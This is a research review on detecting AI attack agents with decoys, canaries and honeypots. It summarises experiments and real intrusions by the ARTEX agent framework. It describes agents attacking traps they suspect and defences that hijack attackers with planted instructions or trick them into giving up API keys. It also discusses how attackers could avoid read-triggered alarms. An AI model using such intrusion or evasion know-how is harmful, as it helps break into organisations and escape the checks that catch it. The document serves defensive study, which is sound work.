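The most important difference is where the decoys were placed. In Study 1, the agent could reach the records without visiting any decoys. In Study 2, the decoy was on the route to the records. In the hit-rate formula, the share of decoys among the things the agent would open therefore rose from zero to nearly one, although the service and its records stayed much the same. Tracebit's fake secrets fall somewhere in between, because an attacker can reach admin without reading any particular one but has good reason to read whatever secrets it can find.

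Roh and colleagues put alarms on parts of the real application as well as on decoys. Before the attack, an AI planner read each application's source code, planted fake pages and credentials, and listed the real parts that an attacker would probably try. A router watched for activity on any of these and sent a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application. The team ran ARTEX against 40 web applications with known critical vulnerabilities and 20 with new ones. ARTEX was told in its brief to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but not whether there was a honeypot.

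ARTEX set off the router after a median of six requests on the first set and five on the second. In 28 of the 51 valid runs, the first alarm came from an attempted attack on a real part of the application that the planner had marked for watching. In the other 23, it came from a planted fake. An attacker can't avoid an alarm on the real vulnerability just by getting better at spotting fakes.

Watching real components would normally increase false alarms. A program that followed ordinary links through the applications never set off the full alarm in 117 runs. This is encouraging, but the program didn't log in, search or upload files, as real users do. Bait on the route can also catch permitted users, and in a fourth study by Ghifiardi a legitimate agent took it.

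Decoys that merely sit next to the real weakness seem to protect less. Roh and colleagues cite AgentTrap, which places watched web addresses beside the vulnerable one and reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. These figures measure prevention, not detection, and an agent could well touch a watched address and still succeed.

Detection also depends on what triggers the alarm. Tracebit's alarm goes off when an agent reads the fake secret, while the alarm in Ghifiardi's Study 2 went off only when the agent tried the fake key. One of the 20 sessions in Study 2 escaped detection because the agent read the page with the fake key but never used the key. An alarm triggered by reading the page would have caught all 20. Tracebit's high figures therefore don't apply to fake keys that raise an alarm only on use.

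Limited evidence suggests that stronger models do better on that second step. In the experiments by Roh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret as its answer in 80 runs with decoys. ARTEX, running a smaller DeepSeek model, reported one as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. Opus also compromised the real application in 5 of 40 tasks despite the basic defence, and ARTEX in none. The comparison is weak because the two attackers used different software and instructions, and the researchers had developed the defence on the tasks that Opus attacked. Submitting a secret also differs from trying a password. Still, the results are what we would expect if capable models read decoys freely but become more selective about what they do with them.

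Finally, the agents had different amounts of exploring to do. Tracebit told its agents to explore the whole account and gave them ten ways to succeed. Ghifiardi's agent in Study 1 had a single goal and a short route to it. In Study 2 the prompt supplied the addresses to try, so the experiment involved hardly any search and tested whether the model would use a fake key. Tracebit's results probably apply best to an intruder that will take whatever it can get. An intruder looking for a specific file could behave much more like the agent in Study 1.

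### What is known about breadth itself

Tracebit's ARTEX test did not vary how widely the agents could search, and its six models differed in speed and skill as well as in what they opened.

Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*. They gave the same attacker, built on OpenAI's older o3-mini model, budgets of $1 to $5 to attack a network of 20 computers, eight of them honeypots. A larger budget let it attack more computers. When it chose targets at random, the share of honeypots it entered rose from 38% at $1 to 58% at $3, and stayed there. For a version that screened targets for signs of deception, the share rose from 33% at $1 to 58% at $5, with a dip at $2.

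A third version divided its money equally among the computers, so a larger budget bought more effort on each one but presumably did not let it reach more of them. It entered 63% of the honeypots at every budget. This suggests that reaching more computers raises the number of honeypots entered, and that extra effort on the same computers adds little.

The experiment has serious limits. There were only three runs at each budget, and the researchers controlled spending rather than the number of computers examined. The network was also unusually full of honeypots. With a $1 budget, the random version entered about three of the eight honeypots on average, so if each had carried an alarm, even the cheapest attacks would usually have triggered one. The results show more touches per run as the search widens, but not how the chance of at least one alarm would change in a company account where fakes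 are rare.

Roh and colleagues also report cases in which the planner failed to mark the vulnerable part of an application for watching. There were six such cases among the applications that ARTEX could compromise when undefended and that had a valid run with the basic defence. In all six, the router still caught ARTEX before it did damage, because ARTEX first touched a fake or attacked another watched part. They conclude that protection in these cases depended on ARTEX probing widely before it reached the real vulnerability. A more accurate attacker that went straight to the vulnerability might have raised no alarm.

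One of the six also shows why the number of requests is a poor measure of breadth. ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to a single upload address that did not exist, so it had explored very little despite the high count. The router confirmed it as an attacker only when it then opened a decoy, 133 seconds into the attack.

Researchers have mostly inferred the effect of search breadth and have not varied it directly. An experiment that varied it would need few enough decoys that an alarm is not almost certain from the start.

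## Tests of whether AI models can tell decoys from real resources

The attack experiments recorded which resources agents touched, but seldom how the agents had assessed them beforehand. Other researchers have shown models a decoy and asked them to assess it. In these tests, most models either mistook well-made decoys for real resources or flagged them as suspicious and attacked anyway. Agents that had been taught about honeypots did far better, at least against widely used designs.

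### Twenty-one models and a questionnaire

Honeyquest is a questionnaire originally written for human hackers. Each question shows a short extract from a computer system, such as a list of files or a web server's log, and the respondent marks the lines that look worth attacking and those that look like traps. Some lines are harmless, some are real weaknesses and some are decoys.

In a study called *Honeyquest for LLMs*, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai put 174 of these questions to 21 models from ten providers and collected three answers per model for each question. Their white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), compares the resulting 10,962 answers with those of 47 human red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them.

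| Material shown | Traps that models attacked | Traps that humans attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of files | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings files | 87% | 54% |
| Web responses | 84% | 36% |
| Web requests | 70% | 30% |
| All | 78.5% | 37% |

The models also marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses for attack, almost the same rate as for traps, while the humans marked 44%. The humans weren't much better at telling traps from real weaknesses, but they marked about half as many of both. So the models' 78.5% rate for traps probably reflects how readily they attack more than how easily traps fool them.

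Decoys easily detect an attacker that goes for everything, but they do little to distract it. When the extracts contained traps, the humans attacked 22% fewer of the real weaknesses, presumably because the traps took up some of their attention. The models showed no such effect. A decoy next to a real database may therefore raise the alarm against an AI agent without protecting the database.

Horizon3 has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells tripwires as well as automated attack testing. The white paper, written for executives, advises them to plant conspicuous bait everywhere. It also says that all 21 models fell for traps more often than "the best human attackers", but the 37% it compares them with is the average for all the humans.

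### Suspicion that does not lead to avoidance

When a model identified a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked the trap 73.4% of the time, only slightly below the rate for all traps. It avoided the trap in 20% of cases. Prinos and colleagues call this the "recognition–action gap" and conclude that defenders can no longer expect capable attackers to be smart enough to avoid traps.

Across all 21 models, how often a model named traps was also almost unrelated to how often it attacked them, with a correlation of 0.08. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in only 10% and attacked 68%. But with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. A comparison between models also cannot show whether a given model avoids the particular lines it suspects.

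The gap may be smaller than the 73.4% suggests. *Hacking the Hackers* quotes four examples of the models' reasoning, and only two show a model attacking something it had itself suspected. One unnamed model called its bait "an obvious honeypot" and attacked it anyway, and Claude Opus 4.7 noted that a line might be a honeypot but judged it worth probing. Opus 4.8 wrote that "Nothing here is shaped like deliberate bait", so it had not recognised the trap. Kimi K2.5 correctly called two lines decoys, then attacked a different line that was also a trap. If the 73.4% includes cases like Kimi's, it counts models that missed a second trap along with models that ignored their own suspicions.

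ARTEX, the attack framework that Roh and colleagues tested, also recognized some traps but missed others. Ten of its reports called some item a decoy or trap, and five of those ten still presented another planted secret as genuine. In one, ARTEX concluded from a failed login that a leaked administrator password was a decoy, but reported the secret key from the same file as real. The researchers did not reconstruct the order in which ARTEX met the items, so it may have accepted some of the fakes before it had reason to be suspicious.

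There is also good evidence that agents avoid a resource when they are sure enough that it is a trap. Tracebit (2026) gave live agents a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries. With the report alone, the number of runs that reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 across four models. Some agents believed the report and stopped early without attacking exploitable targets.

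Part of the difference may be that a document naming the traps is stronger evidence than a vague suspicion. Marking a suspicious line in a questionnaire also has no consequences for the model, whereas touching a canary could end a real attack, and this may explain another part. So the gap between recognition and avoidance probably depends on how sure the agent is and what it could lose, and a questionnaire without penalties is likely to exaggerate the gap.

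### Whether stronger models did better

Prinos and colleagues conclude that capability does not protect a model against traps, and every model they tested attacked more traps than the average human. However, newer versions in two leading families attacked fewer traps than older ones. The share of traps attacked fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. Among the Kimi models, it rose from 61% for K2 Thinking to 92% for the later K2.5.

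A model that attacks fewer traps is not necessarily better at recognising them. Foundation-Sec, a small model specialised for security work, attacked only 63% of traps, fewer than any Claude or GPT model, but it rarely mentioned traps in its reasoning. It may have marked fewer lines of every kind.

Even if the improvement in the Claude and GPT models is real, a slightly wider search would cancel it. The share of decoys attacked fell from 92% to 73%, a factor of only 1.26, and newer agents could easily open 26% more resources.

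### Attacking a fake web service

Honeyquest shows a model a fragment of text, whereas in *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) gave agents a whole fake service to attack. They had a language model imitate each of 16 small web applications, including a forum, a shopping cart and a login service, by writing a reply to every request. For comparison, they built simpler honeypots that replied by fixed rules.

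The test used four attacking agents, two running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two running Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent had a specific goal for each application, such as deleting a database table or changing the administrator's password. The agents were told that the target might be a honeypot and that they could report one and leave.

On average, the agents identified the model-driven honeypots only 24% of the time, but they identified the rule-based ones "at an overwhelming rate". Using a language model is not enough to make a honeypot convincing. Vero and colleagues also tested the Gemini CLI agent on Trapster, an existing honeypot framework with a rule-based version and a model-driven one. The agent identified the rule-based version 97% of the time and the model-driven version 99% of the time. The model-driven version was a poor copy of the application it was imitating, passing only 11% of the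 tests of whether it behaved like that application.

Giving the honeypot's model extra goals also made the honeypots easier to spot. When the team told the model to try to hijack the attacking agent with hidden instructions, the detection rate rose from 24% to 50%. When they told it to convince the agent that the application could not be hacked, the rate rose to 45%, although the agents also stayed longer.

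Gemini CLI's judgements would have been of little use for avoiding honeypots in a real attack. In one comparison, it flagged 33% of the honeypots as decoys, but also 26% of the real applications, which an agent acting on those judgements would have skipped.

Of two models tested in the same simple agent software, the better hacker was worse at spotting honeypots. Sonnet 4.6 broke into 69% of the vulnerable real applications, and Gemini 3 Flash broke into 59%. But against four of the honeypot models, Sonnet identified honeypots at rates of 9% to 19%, compared with 15% to 28% for Gemini. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this is some evidence that better attackers are not automatically better at avoiding decoys.

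The most important result for tripwires may be the number of requests the agents sent. They averaged 78.5 to each model-driven honeypot and 30.7 to each rule-based one. Even the agent that sent the fewest requests to the rule-based honeypots averaged 12. An alarm triggered by the first request would therefore have caught agents that later recognized the honeypot. Honeyval measures how well a honeypot passes as a real service once an agent is inside, which matters for studying attackers. It does not measure whether agents would avoid a honeypot before first contact, because the experimenters sent them to it and gave them no real service as an alternative.

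### Agents with knowledge of deception

The strongest evidence that AI agents can recognise decoys comes from Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*. When they gave the agent knowledge of deception, correct identification of open-source honeypots rose from 19% to 97% with the same three models. A low score without that knowledge is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model could do with it, and an attacker can add knowledge to a prompt much faster than anyone can train a new model.

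The agent also rarely mistook the one real service in the test for a honeypot, doing so in 1 of 142 cases (0.7%). That is below the limit of about 2% in the example based on Pawlick and colleagues' game, so an agent this accurate could reasonably avoid whatever it suspects. The evidence for such a low rate is weak, however, because one error in 142 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, and Cordeiro and colleagues tested only one type of real service.

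The agent gave its verdict only after it had contacted the services and examined their responses. A tripwire triggered by first contact would already have gone off by then, while one triggered only by a break-in might never go off.

In the second study from September 2026, Xie and colleagues let an agent skip computers it suspected were honeypots. The agent ruled out half the honeypots before entering them and didn't reject any real computers. A search twice as wide would cancel that advantage, and the agent did enter more of the honeypots when it had more money to spend.

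### Decoys built for one application

The honeypots in *Rouxii* were open-source, so anyone can study their designs. Defenders can instead build decoys that no attacker has seen before, or that change in response to what the agent does, and two recent systems try this.

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) places a watched address beside a vulnerable one in a web application, where ordinary users would have no reason to visit it. If an agent visits it, a language model writes each reply based on the agent's earlier requests and the current state of the real application, which helps keep the replies consistent. If the agent persists, the replies include stronger hints of a weakness and finally a request for the API key that the agent's software uses to access its own language model. An agent that complies gives the defender one of the attacker's credentials.

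Wang and colleagues tested eight attack agents with two models each and ran every pairing three times, for 48 runs per condition. The attackers reached the real data in 46 runs without a defence, 44 with a decoy that always gave the same reply, and 38 with AgentTrap. The difference between the fixed decoy and AgentTrap could be due to chance. AgentTrap obtained a key in nine runs, all involving two of the agents running DeepSeek models. With those two agents, it obtained a key in all six runs using the smaller Flash model and in three of six using the larger Pro model.

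The Claude models in the test, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, never gave up a key. They recognised the request as attempted credential theft and refused, and they still reached the real data in 16 of 18 runs. Recognition clearly led to avoidance here, and the stronger models were better at it. But a request for an agent's own credentials is unusually suspicious, and the agent sees it only after visiting the watched address. Wang and colleagues report stolen keys and successful attacks but not how many runs touched that address, so their results do not give a hit rate.

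The system in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, by Roh and colleagues, relies more on preparation. It fits decoys to each application before any attack and sends confirmed attackers to an isolated copy. On the 40 applications with known vulnerabilities, the defence cut the number that Claude Opus 4.8 compromised from 26 to 5. ARTEX compromised 20 of the same 40 without the defence and none in 31 valid runs with it. On 20 applications not used in designing the system, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none.

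ARTEX often broke in without detecting that it had been moved to an isolated copy of the application. Its attack succeeded on the copy in 26 of the 51 valid runs with the basic defence. The defence therefore works as long as the attacker sets off one alarm before a working attack reaches the real application, even if the attacker doesn't believe every decoy and its attack succeeds on the copy.

Roh and colleagues detected little benefit from adapting the decoys during an attack. In an extended version, a second model planted new decoys on the copy after the router had confirmed the attacker. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 17 of 51 runs, up from 10, but the difference is not statistically significant. The new decoys could not have improved the hit rate, because they appeared only after the alarm. The case for fitting decoys to an application in advance is fairly strong, but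 the case for adapting them during an attack is still weak in both studies.

Planning the decoys for a typical application cost a little over $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes. At that price, a company could give every application its own set, which should make it less likely that one shared flaw lets an agent avoid them all. But Claude Opus 4.8 planned all the decoys, and decoys written by one model may share a style that another model could learn.

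Neither system has been tested against an agent given the kind of knowledge that Cordeiro and colleagues supplied. Roh and colleagues gave their attackers no procedure for detecting deception, and they list attackers that expect deception as a case still to be tested. The 97% identification rate therefore applies to well-known honeypots, and the near-total protection applies to attackers without special knowledge of decoys. It is still unknown how a well-informed attacker would do against decoys made for one application.

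### From one judgement to a long search

A test that shows a model a decoy and asks for its opinion can at best estimate r, the share of decoys that an agent recognises and avoids. To avoid a read trigger, the agent has to recognise the decoy before opening it. Honeyquest's file lists come closest to testing this, because the model sees only names and similar details. The model attacked 82% of the traps in these lists, so r was at most 18%.

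Avoiding 18% of decoys would make little difference to a wide search. In the account with six decoys among 360 resources, an agent that makes 60 random looks has a 64% chance of hitting a decoy if it avoids none and a 56% chance if it avoids 18%. With 150 looks, the chances are 92% and 87%.

But the value of r could be quite different in a real search. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model in the Horizon3 study answered a fixed prompt in one turn, without tools or memory. The models could not investigate a suspicious file, compare it with others or return to it. An agent on a long search can do all of this, which should help it recognise decoys. But it also makes many more decisions, and one careless decision is enough to set off an alarm.

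There is little evidence on whether exploring more improves an agent's judgement. In a side experiment, Vero and colleagues varied how much Gemini CLI knew about the application at the start. It identified 33% of honeypots with a full description, 45% with only the names of the application's addresses, and 34% with no description. They suggest that having to discover the rest of the application helped in the second case, but the agent had even more to discover when it started with no description. The rates also varied enough between repetitions that the 45% may well be noise.

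A model answering a questionnaire also always sees the decoy, but an agent doing a search may never come across it, as in Ghifiardi's first study. A recognition score could not have predicted that result.

Honeyquest's instructions to mark traps alerted the models that traps might be present, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is taking a test. If a model misses a decoy even when told to look for traps, it will probably miss the same decoy during a long attack, unless something in the surroundings reveals it. Spotting a trap when asked is weaker evidence of what a model would do during an attack, because it may not consider whether traps are present while it is working on the attack.

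## Experiments with attackers who know that decoys may exist

In most experiments, attackers who were told that a network might contain decoys made less progress than attackers who were not told. In the largest experiment with people, the warned attackers also set off more alarms.

### Professional hackers with and without a warning

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the design of that experiment, in which more than 130 professional red-teamers attacked a simulated company network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants that "There may be deception on the network." One of the four groups therefore received a warning about decoys that did not exist.

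*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results of 123 participants, who each had a day to attack 50 real computers. Two of the groups also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real computers would but ignored everything else, so every attack on them failed. The researchers left several machines open to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows, which gave them one measure of participants' progress.

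| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines (average) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| EternalBlue failure messages (whole group) | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |
| Participants who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time to first decoy alert | – | – | 21 min | 12 min |
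| Participants with a login attempt on a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

Participants who faced decoys and had been warned that they might made the least progress. Those who faced decoys without a warning wasted the most effort, apparently because they kept retrying attacks that could not work and blamed themselves or their tools. However, failure messages did not differ significantly between groups, and too few people took files (four in one group and two in another) for that difference to mean much.

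Warning participants about decoys when there were none had no statistically significant effect, although some participants blamed their failures on decoys and one complained that the network "was filled with deception". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the bluff did not work well because their simulated network lacked the errors and oddities that people could have mistaken for decoys.

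Every participant who faced decoys, warned or not, set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The warned group triggered its first alert sooner and set off more alerts just by contacting decoys, about 17,900 per person compared with 12,700 in the unwarned group. Some warned participants seem to have gone looking for the deception, and one participant later regretted the time this had taken.

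But the warned participants were only about half as likely as the unwarned ones to try to log in to a decoy. An alarm that fires on any contact would have caught everyone in both groups, while one that fires only on a login attempt would have caught about three-quarters of the unwarned group and just over a third of the warned group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute the drop to slower progress rather than deliberate avoidance, since the warned participants kept triggering alerts throughout the day.

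These results may not carry over to an intruder who fears getting caught. Nobody was defending the network, and alerts had no consequences for the participants. Half of the computers were decoys, far more than in most real networks, so anyone who scanned the network was bound to touch some.

### Vague warnings and exact knowledge

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an earlier case study in which a team of three experts attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, the team knew nothing about the decoys and aimed 83% of its attacks at them, although decoys made up only 19% of the machines.

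Before the second attack, the researchers told the team of experts that there were decoys. The team still could not identify them, but abandoned the old Windows XP machines it had favoured and concentrated on Windows 7, although there were real machines and decoys of both kinds. In the third round, the researchers again warned of decoys, but there were none. The team spent a long time hunting for them, labelled some real machines as fake with great confidence, and never worked out that the warning was false.

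For the fourth round, the researchers gave the experts the decoy system's user guide. The experts found the decoys harder to spot than they had expected, but they now knew what set off an alarm and avoided detection, though they had to use slower, older techniques.

A single team that learned from each round is weak evidence on its own, but the contrast between its second and fourth rounds fits the later evidence. Ferguson-Walter reports that in the Tularosa study, warned participants who faced decoys misidentified 45% more machines than unwarned ones, a count that includes mistakes about the operating system. In the tests by Cordeiro and colleagues, the AI agents that improved from 19% to 97% had received specific clues about known honeypots, which is closer to reading the user guide than to hearing a vague warning.

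### AI agents told to expect deception

Tracebit's June 2026 benchmark, which hrbrmstr describes as a replication of the Tularosa study, tested the effect of vaguely warning AI agents that deception might be present. Tracebit reports that the warning cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%. In its July paper, Tracebit defines full compromise as administrator access plus a lasting foothold in the account. The comparison comes from 599 scored runs with ten models under four conditions.

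If the four conditions had equal numbers of runs, there were about 30 full compromises in 150 runs without the warning and four or five with it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. hrbrmstr also notes a big drop for Claude Opus 4.7, so the effect was not limited to weak models.

How often the warned agents touched a canary matters more for the reliability of tripwires than the drop in compromises does. Neither Tracebit's announcement nor Brucato's summary gives that figure, and it can't be inferred from the drop. Warned agents may have read fewer of the stored secrets, in which case they probably touched fewer canaries. Or they may have read just as many but hesitated to use what they found. In that second case the hit rate would barely change, because Tracebit's canaries trigger when read. The people in the Tularosa study behaved more like the second case.

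According to hrbrmstr, the Honeyquest researchers see a conflict between Tracebit's result and their own. Their instructions also alerted the models to possible traps, but the models still attacked most of them. The researchers want further work on whether the test environment, the prompts or the kinds of decoy explain the difference.

The two results may not conflict, because Honeyquest counts the traps that a model chooses to attack, while Tracebit's figure counts successful attacks on the account. Warned participants in the Tularosa study contacted more decoys and also made less progress, so an AI agent could do the same.

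### A document that calls real targets fake

In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026), agents could find false information about decoys in the account itself. The company ran 773 assessments with seven models, about ten for each model and scenario. Each agent had up to two hours. The baseline account contained ordinary canaries. Tracebit then added nine traps, one at a time and then all together, and counted how many runs reached at least one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges.

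The clearest case of misplaced avoidance came from one of the nine, a fake security report. It cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 in a comparison using GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. A vague warning leaves an agent to guess which resources are fake, but the fake report identified the wrong ones, which protected the real targets.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, reached objectives sooner when the report was present, according to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, a fuller account of the study. The report probably also served as a list of the account's weak points, which is useful to an agent that doesn't believe the labels. Planting such a document may therefore help or hurt the defender, depending on how credulous the attacker is.

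With all nine traps in place, 13 of 70 runs reached an objective, compared with 70 of 71 in the baseline. Astra succeeded in 8 of its 10 runs, Claude Opus in 3 and GLM in 2, and the other four models failed in all 40 of theirs. But the traps lengthened Astra's average run from 9 minutes to 81 and reduced the number of objectives it completed per run from 2.4 to 1.1.

Tracebit says "we've already found more capable models harder to deceive". Astra's results support this only if resisting traps counts as part of capability. In the baseline account, Astra completed about as many objectives per run as the seven-model average of 2.48, so it stood out as an attacker only when traps were present. The software around the model also seems to matter. Astra reached no objective in ten runs when the ARTEX attack framework ran it a month later in an account that also had nine traps.

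The company is more optimistic about the longer term. It argues that a good attacker has to explore unfamiliar surroundings and follow promising leads, so training an attacker that never falls for deception will be very difficult. It admits to being "naturally biased" on this point, and expects its research to end up in future models' training data.

### What avoidance costs the searcher

Suspicion helps an attacker only if the attacker suspects decoys more than real resources. In the earlier example of an account with six decoys among 360 resources, an agent that opens 60 resources at random has a 64% chance of touching a decoy. If a warning makes the agent more cautious but no better at recognizing decoys, it might skip half of the resources it would have opened. The chance of an alarm would then fall to 40%, the same as if the agent had simply halved its search.

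The agent's chance of success can fall much further, because the attack fails if the agent avoids any one of the real resources it needs, while a single decoy is enough to raise an alarm. Suppose the attack depends on three particular real resources, and the agent independently has an even chance of avoiding each one. It would then succeed only an eighth as often, so a success rate of 20% would fall to 2.5%.

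The drop is close to the one in Tracebit's benchmark, but the agents there may have failed for a different reason. The drop would be smaller for an agent with several alternative routes.

An agent that searches widely is still likely to trigger an alarm even if it suspects decoys and opens fewer resources. If suspicion cuts the number it opens from 150 to 75, the chance of an alarm falls from 92% to 72%, and the three-step attack succeeds an eighth as often.

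An agent that accurately recognizes half of the decoys, and avoids only those, has a 39% chance of setting off an alarm after 60 looks. This is so close to the nervous agent's chance that a defender who counted only alarms could not tell the two agents apart, but the accurate agent's attack is as likely to succeed as before.

The Tularosa study offers some evidence of this kind of misplaced caution. Warned participants took an average of 175 minutes to aim their main attack tool at a real machine, compared with 129 minutes for unwarned participants, although the difference could be due to chance. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, but also mistook several real machines for decoys. That participant reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

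However, the warned group contacted decoys more often, so the warning did not make people look at less. It seems to have made them more hesitant about what to attack. A warning will lower the hit rate of a read trigger more if it narrows an AI agent's search than if it narrows only the agent's choice of targets.

### Catching attackers and putting them off

Deterrence means that an attacker gives up or leaves a target alone, whether or not anyone has detected the attacker. Some traps detect and stop an agent at the same time. In Tracebit's July experiment, the text that halted the agents was inside a canary, so reading it also triggered an alert. The share of runs that completed any attack path fell from 91% to 15%, and Tracebit reports that every run that completed one had triggered an alert.

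A warning or a fake report can turn an agent away before it touches anything. The defender may then never learn that someone has a stolen key, and the intruder can try again with a better agent. But traps can reduce harm without reducing alarms. In the ARTEX runs reported by Tracebit, canaries and other traps kept most attacks from succeeding, yet every run touched a canary.

Whether a defender should welcome fewer alarms depends partly on how quickly it responds to them. If 20 of 100 unwarned attacks end in full compromise, and canaries give timely notice of about 96% of those 20, roughly the rate in Tracebit's June runs that reached admin, fewer than one will go unnoticed. When the attackers are warned about decoys, only three of 100 attacks succeed, but these may come from the agents that are best at avoiding canaries, and in the worst case all three go unnoticed.

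A company that acts on every alert in time to stop the attack would then be worse off for warning attackers. A company that reads its alerts the next morning would be much better off, because it would suffer three compromises instead of 20. The warning would help the first company only if canaries still caught at least about 73% of the warned attackers that would otherwise succeed.

The number of alarms can also fall while the amount of harm stays exactly the same. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) shows this with an economic model of fake keys that raise an alarm when someone uses them. The defender wants intruders to be only just willing to use a key, because that allows the largest share of fakes. But an undecided intruder also has the most to gain from checking whether the key is real.

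Suppose 100 intruders each find one key, and 50 of the keys are fake. An intruder gains 1 by using a real key and loses 1 by using a fake. Intruders can first check a key perfectly and silently, but checking lowers their payoff. If the reduction is more than 0.5, nobody checks, and all 50 fakes can raise an alarm. If it is 0.2, intruders will use a key unchecked only when at most 20% of keys of that kind are fake. The defender can then mix just 12 fakes in with the real keys, and has to leave the other 38 where they are obviously bait. If the reduction is 0.1, the defender can mix in only five.

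The number of alarms therefore falls from 50 to 12 and then to 5, while intruders use all 50 real keys in every case. The number falls even though nobody carries out a check, because the possibility of one changes what the defender can do. Anyone who judged the threat by the number of alarms would conclude that it had fallen by 90%.

The defender could instead use the decoys to deter intruders. If a check costs 0.2, placing all 50 decoys among 12 of the real keys would make that group so risky that intruders would neither use nor check the keys in it. Those 12 real keys would be safe, and no alarm would sound. The other 38 real keys would have no decoys among them, so intruders who found them would use them without raising an alarm. Gans finds that deterrence can be the better choice when checking is cheap, depending on how many decoys there already are and what it costs to rearrange them.

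## What real attacks show

Attackers have used AI agents in real intrusions since at least August 2026. The agents work fast and leave plenty of traces, which should make them easier for tripwires to catch, but no public report seems to describe a decoy catching one of these intrusions. Honeypots on the open internet catch many attackers, but they can't show how many others avoid them.

### How widely the agents search

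Most of the evidence concerns ARTEX, the attack framework that touched a canary in all 59 of Tracebit's laboratory runs. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it to speed up work they were already doing, such as mapping networks and attacking passwords. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another attack, through a backup service, gave the attackers a route to more than 2,250 of the service's customers.

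Tracebit relays several figures from Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). One agent listed over 110,000 Active Directory objects (entries for things like users, computers and groups) from a single server. Another generated 240 log events while attacking a web application. One attacker went from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and once in 15 minutes. The FBI also cites over 110,000 objects, but its advisory draws on other published reports, so this may well be the same intrusion.

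Neither the 110,000 objects nor the 240 events measures how widely an agent searched. Listing a directory, like listing the 300 resources in the example account, usually triggers no alarm. A defender can have Active Directory log every read of a particular entry, but legitimate software that lists the whole directory would then set off the alarm too. The 240 events came from an agent trying to take control of a server through its database, so they may reflect persistence with one target more than a wide search.

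How the agent uses the list matters much more. Suppose ten of the 110,000 entries are decoy accounts that raise an alarm when someone tries to log in. An agent that tries to log in to 100 accounts at random has less than a 1% chance of hitting a decoy. If it tries one common password on every account, it will hit all ten.

Agents do attack in this second way. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes campaigns that the cloud security company Wiz has investigated, in which agents try passwords in bulk and probe every address they can find. The FBI lists a case in which the agent ARTEX made more than 500 requests to guess the names of folders on a website. A decoy folder with a guessable name would probably have caught it.

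Some attacks are broad because they target many organisations. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike on one operator who aimed ARTEX at more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attacker got into nine of them and continued working there. Trent also repeats press comments that about 70% of the targets showed signs of intrusion, which would be around 140 organisations, but some of that evidence is of only moderate confidence.

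Searching 200 organisations instead of one does not make an agent more likely to be caught inside any particular one. If each organisation had a 5% chance of catching the agent, at least one would almost certainly do so, but the others would benefit only if they heard about it in time and could recognise the same attacker. Recognising the attacker can be difficult. In a campaign that McCarthy and Ramati followed across more than a dozen organisations, almost every request came from a different internet address, and more than 220 addresses were used against a single target.

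### Speed in exchange for stealth

According to Tracebit, Google says that frameworks like ARTEX sacrifice stealth for speed. Their agents try many routes at once and move on when one fails, which leaves a record of each failure. An intruder who wants to stay hidden can instead work slowly, try few things and copy the habits of ordinary users.

The agents in these attacks issue commands far faster than a person can. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour, and Trent gives CrowdStrike's case as over 1,500 an hour, compared with a historical ceiling of about 40 for a person typing. In one of Google's cases, an agent used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 of the victim's staff. Agents in the campaigns that McCarthy and Ramati describe put labels such as "pentest" and running task numbers on the things they created.

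A noisy attack helps a defender only if someone can distinguish it from other activity. Tracebit points out that the 240 log events were mixed in with everything else that happened on the system, so the usual argument for decoys still applies.

The alarm also has to arrive in time. The FBI reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In an earlier case that Google investigated, agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. An alert from a decoy AWS key can take up to 30 minutes to arrive. It would still be useful in a three-hour attack, but could easily have come too late in the 15-minute case.

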